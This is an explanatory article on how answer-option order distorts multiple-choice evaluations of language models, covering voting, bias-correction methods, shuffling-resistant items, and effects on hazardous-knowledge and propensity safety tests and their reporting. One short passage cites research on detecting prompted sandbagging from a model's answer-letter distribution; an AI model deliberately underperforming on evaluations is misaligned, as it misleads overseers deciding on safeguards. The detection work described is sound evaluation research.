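Comparing two models' scores without matching their option orders can make the difference between them look very uncertain. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) moved the correct answers in MMLU-Pro to each letter in turn. They report that two versions of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters, can look almost equal, at 70.5% and 69.5%, or far apart, at 75% and 63%. These figures seem to be each model's lowest and highest scores. If so, the close result compares the larger model's worst placement with the smaller model's best, and the gap would probably vary less if both models were tested with the same placement.

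### Averaging scores or combining answers

An evaluator with four answers to each item can mark all four and average the marks, or combine them into one answer and mark that. In the 200-item example, if the model gets each uncertain item right in two of the four rotations, averaging the marks gives 70%.

A majority vote on the same 800 answers can give a different score. If the two wrong answers to each uncertain item are different options, the correct option beats each of them by two votes to one, and the score is 80%. If they are the same option, the vote is tied. Breaking ties at random gives 70%, while Khan and L's rule, which requires the correct option to be the only winner, gives 60%.

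The average is the accuracy someone can expect when asking the model once, whereas the vote gives the accuracy of a system that asks four times and combines the answers. Wang makes the same distinction for repeated answers, since averaging leaves the expected score unchanged but voting changes it. An evaluator should use a vote to estimate a product's accuracy only if the product also combines answers by voting.

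In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) measured how much a vote over rotations of the option order adds. They gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions, with and without an instruction to reason first.

| Model | One answer | Vote over rotations | One answer, with reasoning | Vote, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 82.1% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 85.4% | 86.8% | 90.3% |
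| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 61.9% | 65.6% | 70.7% |

Without reasoning, the vote added 0.3 to 2.8 points and needed four calls instead of one. Reasoning added 1.0 to 7.3 points with one longer call. Part of Claude Haiku 4.5's gain from voting may be unrelated to option order, because the scoring program could not use 35 of the model's 1,140 single answers and counted them as wrong, while the vote produced a usable answer to every question.

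A vote over a fixed set of orders also has a flip rate of zero by definition, because it returns one option per item. This zero does not measure how sure the model is. If the set consists of rotations, the result can still depend on the order the evaluator started from. *IJev* (2026) removes this dependence by first scoring each option with a separate yes-or-no question. It then sorts the options by score, so it starts from the same order however the options were originally listed.

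### Correcting for a preference or combining two orders

Majority voting needs only the letters the model chooses. An evaluator who can also obtain the probability of each letter can use other methods, and Ok, Park and Lee compared two of them in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (October 2026).

PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates how much a model favours each letter regardless of content, then divides the model's answer probabilities by that preference. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 40%, 35%, 15% and 10% on one item, and its general preference for the letters is 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. Dividing gives 1.0, 1.4, 0.75 and 0.67, so the answer changes from A to B. Researchers Ok, Park and Lee estimated the preference from 5% of the items, asked in every rotation. With four options, this takes an average of 1.15 calls per item.

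The reversal product method runs each item in one order and in the reverse order, multiplies the two probabilities for each option, and chooses the option with the largest product. For example, if the option "75" gets 50% at A and 20% at D, its product is 0.10. If the option "76" gets 35% at B and 50% at C, its product is 0.175, so the method chooses 76. This takes two model calls per item.

Reversing the order of four options swaps A with D and B with C. Averaging over both orders therefore exactly cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, because an option loses in one order what it gains in the other. Averaging does not reduce a preference for the ends over the middle, because an option at an end stays at an end. Nor does it reduce a preference for the middle, like the one Attali and Bar-Hillel found in people.

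The table covers open models on benchmarks with at least three options. Rank reversals are the share of model pairs whose accuracy ranking changes with the rotation. The last column shows the increase in the share of items with the same wrong answer in every rotation.

| Method | Placement range, in points | Rank reversals | Change in accuracy, in points | Increase in stable wrong answers, in points |
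|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | 0 | 0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal product both roughly halved the placement range, but only the reversal product reduced rank reversals. Two models can change places only if some of their answers change with the option order, and PriDe barely reduced the number of answers that do. It stopped answers from changing on 3.5% of items but made them start changing on another 2.7%. The reversal product stopped answers from changing on 15.9% of items and made them start changing on only 0.9%.

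However, 39% of the items that the reversal product stopped from flipping settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other, so the method mostly made existing errors consistent rather than creating new ones. Still, an evaluator who reported only the lower flip rate would overstate the improvement.

### Spending compute on more orders

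Asking a question in more orders takes computing power that could be used in other ways. In November 2026, Khan and colleagues tested one such trade-off in *Bits or permutations?*, using the two small Qwen3 models. Storing each weight with fewer bits reduces the computing power needed for each call, so they could ask each question in more orders with the same total. They measured computing use as the amount of weight data the model reads, counting one call at 16 bits as 1.

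| Bits per weight | Orders averaged | Cost | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |

Using two option orders with 6-bit weights gave higher accuracy than one order with 16-bit weights, and cost less. Four orders with 4-bit weights gave no net gain, because the extra orders only made up for the accuracy lost to lower precision. With 3-bit weights, both models were close to guessing, and no number of orders helped. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend 6-bit weights and as many orders as the budget allows, up to four.

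The result depends on these models losing no accuracy with 6-bit storage, which may not hold elsewhere. The compression was simulated, and the measure of computing resources leaves out some of the work a real system does. The more general finding is that the second order brought most of the benefit. At 16 bits, it added 3.5 and 3.2 points, while all three extra orders together added 5.3 and 3.8.

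The method of combining results across orders mattered less. Averaging the probabilities, averaging their logarithms and voting gave similar accuracy, though voting left somewhat more answers dependent on the starting order.

An evaluator can also make fewer calls by using extra orders on only some questions. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* describes a scheme in which every question gets one call and a chosen subset also gets the other rotations. With four options and a quarter of the questions in the subset, this averages 1.75 calls per question instead of four.

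Uncertain questions are the natural choice for the subset. Khan and colleagues grouped questions by the gap between the two most probable options. In the group with the smallest gap, about 70% of pairs of orders gave different answers, compared with at most 2% in the group with the largest. But they measured the gap over several orders, and the gap from a single call is a rougher guide. After compression to 4 bits, even the group with the largest original gap had flip rates of 51% and 17%, so an evaluator has to choose the subset again for each version of a model. A flip rate measured only on uncertain questions would be far higher than the rate for the whole test.

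### Items that resist shuffling

Some questions change meaning when their options move. Of the 1,140 MMLU questions that Hanna and Feng sampled, 78 had an option such as "all of the above" or "none of the above". That option was the correct answer to 41 of the 78, and it was at D in 37 of those 41.

Options like "all of the above" can make a model appear to prefer some positions over others. In one of their methods, Hanna and Feng showed a model each option alone and asked for a score from 0 to 100, so the model never received a position or a letter. Yet GPT-4.1 mini was right on only 77.4% of the questions whose correct answer was at D in the published order, compared with 83.5% to 86.6% for the other letters. The figure for D rose to 82.6% when questions whose correct answer referred to other options were excluded. Most of the gap therefore came from these options, which make little sense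 on their own.

An evaluator can often rewrite an option that refers to others by position or letter so that it works in any order. "All of the other options" works in any position, and "both heat and light" does not depend on which letters heat and light have. If the letters must stay, a program has to update them, so that "Both A and B" becomes "Both B and C" when the two options move down one place. The evaluator should use the rewritten item in every order, including the published one, or the results will mix the effect of the new wording with the effect of the new order.

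The alternative is to keep "all of the above" in last place and shuffle only the options before it, which gives a four-option item six possible orders. If "all of the above" is correct, the correct answer is always in last place, so the item can count towards accuracy but not towards the placement range.

Numerical options listed in order are a milder problem, because the item keeps its meaning however they are arranged. Rotating 10, 20, 30, 40 once gives 40, 10, 20, 30, which breaks the sequence in one place, while reversing it gives 40, 30, 20, 10, which is still in numerical order. An order and its reversal therefore suit numerical items better than rotations do, although the correct answer then appears in only two of the four positions.

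An evaluator can also measure the effect of listing numbers in order by scrambling the distractors while keeping the correct answer in the same position. For example, if 20 is correct, it is second in both 10, 20, 30, 40 and 30, 20, 40, 10. A lower average score on the scrambled lists, over many items, would then come from the broken sequence or the distractors' new positions, not from the position of the correct answer.

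## What order means for safety evaluations and their reports

Safety evaluators give language models two kinds of multiple-choice test. One measures hazardous knowledge, such as how to work with dangerous viruses, and has correct answers. Option order can move a model's score on this kind of test across a threshold. The other kind tests which of several actions a model would take or recommend, and has no correct answers. Here, option order can make a model appear to have an attitude that it doesn't have.

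### Claims that a model has or lacks dangerous knowledge

Developers use scores on hazardous-knowledge tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* describes an early example (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI concluded that its model o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices with hands-on laboratory work. The company cited three multiple-choice tests because a direct laboratory test was still in development. If it had found a high risk, its voluntary commitments would have required it to add safeguards before releasing the model.

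To show that a model has some knowledge, an evaluator must rule out other causes of a high score, such as lucky guesses, memorised answers, or correct answers in positions the model favours. It is harder to show that a model lacks the knowledge, because a low score in one format doesn't show that the score would stay low in another. The evaluator must rule out whatever could hide the knowledge, such as a strong position preference that overrides partial knowledge, a scoring program that misreads replies, or refusals counted as wrong answers.

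If the published answer keys are nearly balanced, option order alone will rarely determine whether a model can be called above or below a threshold. In the earlier example, slightly uneven keys moved a test-taker's score only between 69.2% and 70.8%. Those scores are on opposite sides of a 70% threshold, but with 200 items the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either way, so neither score is enough to place the test-taker above or below it. An evaluator can claim that a model is on one side of the threshold only if the whole interval is on that side. A score of 66% would not support a claim either way, because its interval includes 70%.

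Evaluations now usually find that strong models have the knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had quickly saturated, with models scoring clearly above human experts. Option order cannot overturn such a result if the lead is large. If a model averages 95% over the four positions of the correct answer, it scores at least 80% at the worst position, because its scores at the other three cannot exceed 100%. Order matters more on new, harder tests and for weaker models, where it is still plausible to claim that a model lacks the knowledge.

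### Right in every order, in some or in none

An average score doesn't show whether a model knows some answers firmly or many answers uncertainly. Evaluators can show this by reporting the share of items that the model gets right in every order, in only some orders, and in none. The table compares four imaginary test-takers on four-option items, with each item asked in all four rotations of its options. The last column gives the score from a majority vote over the four answers, with ties broken at random.

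| Test-taker | Every order | Some orders | No order | Average | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 0.4% | 68% | 32% | 25% | 25% |
| Always answers A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Knows 60%, firmly wrong on the rest | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every item in every order | 13% | 84% | 3% | 60% | 77% |

The last two test-takers both average 60% but would justify different decisions. Suppose the threshold is 70%. Asking the firm one again with the options in other orders doesn't raise its score, so the claim that it lacks the knowledge is fairly secure. The uncertain one reaches 77% if a user asks each question four times and takes the most common answer, assuming its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. A report that gave only the average would not show this difference.

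A large "some orders" share is not evidence of knowledge by itself, since someone who always answers A gets every item right in exactly one rotation. Readers also need the average accuracy to interpret it. The first two test-takers are right 25% of the time, the rate expected from blind guessing, while the uncertain one is right far more often.

Other formats avoid part of the problem. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, says its question-and-answer tests require the model either to select all the correct options or to write an open answer. If a select-all question has five options and at least one is correct, there are 31 possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. The options still appear in an order, though, and a model might select the early ones too readily. Open-answer questions have no options to order, but someone has to grade the answers.

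Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, proposes using the distribution of a model's chosen answer letters as a sign that it is deliberately underperforming. So far, only one small model has shown the pattern.

### When a position preference looks like an attitude

In a test of values or propensities, the score is how often the model chooses a particular kind of option. Suppose each item offers a worrying action and a harmless one, and a model with no preference between them chooses A 60% of the time. The model looks reckless if the worrying action is always A, because it chooses that action 60% of the time, and cautious if the worrying action is always B, because the figure falls to 40%. If each item is asked in both orders, the average is 50%.

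Balancing removes the false attitude, but a result of 50% is still ambiguous. It could come from the model without an attitude, or from a model that firmly chooses the worrying action on half of the items and rejects it on the other half. The second model never changes its answer when the options are swapped, whereas the model without an attitude, if it chooses afresh each time, changes its answer on 52% of items.

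Yet the 52% alone would not reveal the model's preference for A, because the model changes its answer 48% of the time when the identical prompt is repeated. The preference is clear only from how often the model picks each letter, which is 60% for A and 40% for B.

Personality and mental health questionnaires have a similar weakness. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, gave three models the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four answers numbered from 0 (no symptom) to 3 (severe). They also reversed the order of the answers and renumbered them, so that 3 meant no symptom, and converted the results back to the usual scale. In the normal order, Qwen's score was in the healthy range, GPT-4o mini's indicated a mild mood disturbance and Llama's indicated moderate depression. With the answers reversed, the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell significantly,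 enough to put both in a less severe range, while Qwen's rose slightly.

A preference for later or higher-numbered answers would explain the two falls. It would raise the depression score when the last answer is the most severe and lower it when the last answer is the mildest. The experiment cannot separate the effect of an answer's position from the effect of its number, because the two changed together, as position and letter do in ordinary shuffling.

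A questionnaire score can also be meaningless after balancing the answer order. Suppose a model ignores the content and chooses the four answers, from first to last, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. It scores 42 out of 63 in the normal order and 21 in the reversed one. The average is 31.5, which the usual cut-offs class as severe depression, although the answers were random.

### Two recent tests without a key

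*GYROval*, a September 2026 benchmark of cultural values, shows how a fixed option order can complicate a comparison between models. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible responses, such as a more obedient and a more independent one. A model's score is the share of its answers that express the value being counted. Each scenario's options always appeared in the same order. A word-based check could identify which option expressed the counted value in 141 items, and in 129 of those it was the second option.

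On those 141 items, a model with no values would score 58% if it picked the second option 60% of the time, and 42% if it picked the first option 60% of the time. That gap of 17 points (before rounding) would look like a cultural difference. The second options were also slightly longer on average and more often contained hedging words, which could also lead a model to choose them for reasons unrelated to values.

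Didenko and colleagues found that the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable across topics, roles, languages and temperature settings. This is useful evidence that the ranking is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the ranking reflects values, because a model that favours the second option on every topic would keep its place for that reason alone. The researchers acknowledge that an uncorrected preference for one position would add a constant offset to a model's score. They had fixed the order of the options after a pilot found that it had no substantial effect, but no record remains of how many items or which models the pilot included.

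Most models answered each item 30 times at a setting that makes repeated answers almost identical. Splitting those into 15 runs in each order would have measured position preference without adding any runs. Didenko and colleagues plan such a rerun on some of the models. They also point out that many measures of position bias need an answer key, and they recommend checks that don't, such as position shares and flip rates.

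*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by contrast, reshuffled the options on every run and counted answers by their meaning. In the five-option questions about escalation, each of its eight models chose each position between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, close to the even share of 20%. Choices were less even in the two-option questions about arms control, where Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65.3% of the time.

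From this figure we can work out what a fixed order would have done. With random orders, "cooperate" is second half of the time and "do not cooperate" is second the other half, so:

share choosing second = ½ × (cooperates when that is second + refuses when that is second)

The share that refuses when refusing is second is 100% minus the share that cooperates when cooperating is first. Rearranging gives:

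cooperates when second − cooperates when first = 2 × 65.3% − 100% = about 31 points

Moving the word "cooperate" from first place to second would therefore raise Llama's apparent willingness to cooperate by about 31 points, as much as the gap between the most cooperative model in the benchmark, ERNIE at 59%, and the least cooperative, GLM at 28%. The researchers judged that position was not a major concern. This is reasonable for their averages, because randomizing the order cancels the preference for one position, but results from a fixed order could have been badly misleading.

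Position may have mattered more in arms control because models often preferred neither option. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. They chose it in only 12 of 64 escalation answers. A model that would prefer a third option has little reason to choose one listed option over the other, so their order can influence its choice more. The sample is too small to confirm this explanation.

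The benchmark also shows a limit of reshuffling the options on every run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, but each run both changed the option order and randomly sampled a new answer from the model. The figure therefore doesn't separate the effect of order from the variation that occurs when the same question is repeated in the same order.

Such problems may affect much of the research on models' opinions. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues of 43 models, whose answers to survey questions became closer to random after adjustment for the order and labels of the options. Much of what had looked like opinion in that study was a preference for a particular letter or position.

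### What developers and evaluation software disclose

Published safety reports often give the number of answers a developer collected, but this number is less informative if the options were in the same order every time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the disclosures of seven AI companies as of July 2025. Two companies gave details about tools and repeated attempts for some tests, two mentioned neither, and three had reported no tests. One company gave its results on multiple-choice questions about biological risk as "consensus@32", the most common of 32 answers.

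Voting over repeated attempts removes much of a model's random variation, but it can strengthen a position preference if the options always appear in the same order. Suppose a model does not know the answer to a two-option item and picks A on 60% of attempts. If it answers 32 times in the same order and a coin toss settles ties, A wins the vote about 87% of the time. With 16 attempts in each order and votes counted by option text, the preference cancels out and each option wins half of the time. Readers of a consensus score therefore need to know whether the order changed between attempts.

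Evaluation software makes shuffling easy but leaves the decision to the user. Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute, can shuffle the options when it loads the questions, and it then updates the recorded letter of the correct answer, according to its documentation page, UK AISI's *Solvers*. The user can also set a seed, a number that lets the program repeat the same shuffle. Because the shuffle happens at loading, repeated attempts at a question within one run use the same order, so an evaluator who wants several orders has to load the questions several times with different seeds.

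### Official guidance, and the older standard for human tests

Recent official guidance covers many settings related to option order, but not the order itself. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers multiple-choice tests of capability but excludes tests of propensity, where a position preference distorts results most.

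The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of what a model received and wrote, record all settings, run several trials per item, report uncertainty and state how they combined the answers to each item. Readers could recover the option orders from the prompts in the logs, but not from the published score alone.

The Network suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment, but this recommendation needs care when applied to answer order. In a test of hazardous knowledge, the worst case is that a model knows more than its average score indicates, so the share of items it answers correctly in every order is the wrong figure to use. For the uncertain test-taker in the earlier table, that share was 13%, while a vote across orders scored 77%.

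The Network also advises evaluators to adjust prompts on one part of a test and keep a separate part, typically 20–30% of the items, for the final score. This prevents an evaluator from choosing the order that best suits the final items. But it leaves only 40 to 60 items from a test of 200 for the final score, few enough that extra answer orders are worth running.

The Network's guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency, that sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Extra option orders mostly improve the estimate of the first. NIST's proposed method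 uses generalised linear mixed models, a family that includes the Rasch model, and NIST illustrates it with 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. An evaluator could add a term for the position of the correct answer to such a statistical model, as Hohensinn and Baghaei did for human candidates.

Human testing has a stricter tradition. Under the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, which three American professional associations publish jointly, a developer who claims that scores from alternate forms (versions) of a test are interchangeable should give a rationale and supporting evidence. If the claim depends on equating, the developer should also document the method and its accuracy.

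A benchmark with shuffled options is effectively an alternate form of the published one. An evaluator who compares a new shuffled score with an old score in the published order is assuming that the two forms are interchangeable. The evaluator can test that assumption by running the same models on both forms, as Ku did with the law school test, but not by logging the settings. The 1986 reading anomaly shows what can happen without such a check. The check is even more important for a test of values, because a new order can change the sign of a result as well as its size.

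### A reporting list

The list below would fit in a short table in a model's safety report. The last column gives invented figures for a test of 200 four-option items. If a test has no key, the evaluator should replace the key's position with the position of the counted option, and the mean score with the share of responses that chose that option.

| What to report | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
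| Ordering rule and seed | Others can recreate the exact prompts | All rotations of one random order per item, seed 42 |
| Orders per item | Flip rates and strict scores depend on the number of orders | 4, except for the unshuffled items |
| Key distribution | Uneven keys reward or punish a position preference | 25% at each letter after rotation; 30/30/20/20 as published |
| Readout | A misread letter can look like an order effect | Letter on the last line after written reasoning; 3 of 788 replies unreadable and marked wrong |
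| Mean and uncertainty | A threshold decision needs a range as well as a score | 70%, with a 95% interval of 64% to 76% for similar items |
| Flips beside repeat disagreement | Some answers change even when the order does not | 14% changed between two orders; 6% when the same prompt was repeated |
| Letter shares | They show whether the changing answers favour a letter | A 27%, B 25%, C 25%, D 23% |
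| Items left unshuffled | Their keys stay in place, so they can't be used to measure position | 4 items with "all of the above", excluded from the flip rate and letter shares |
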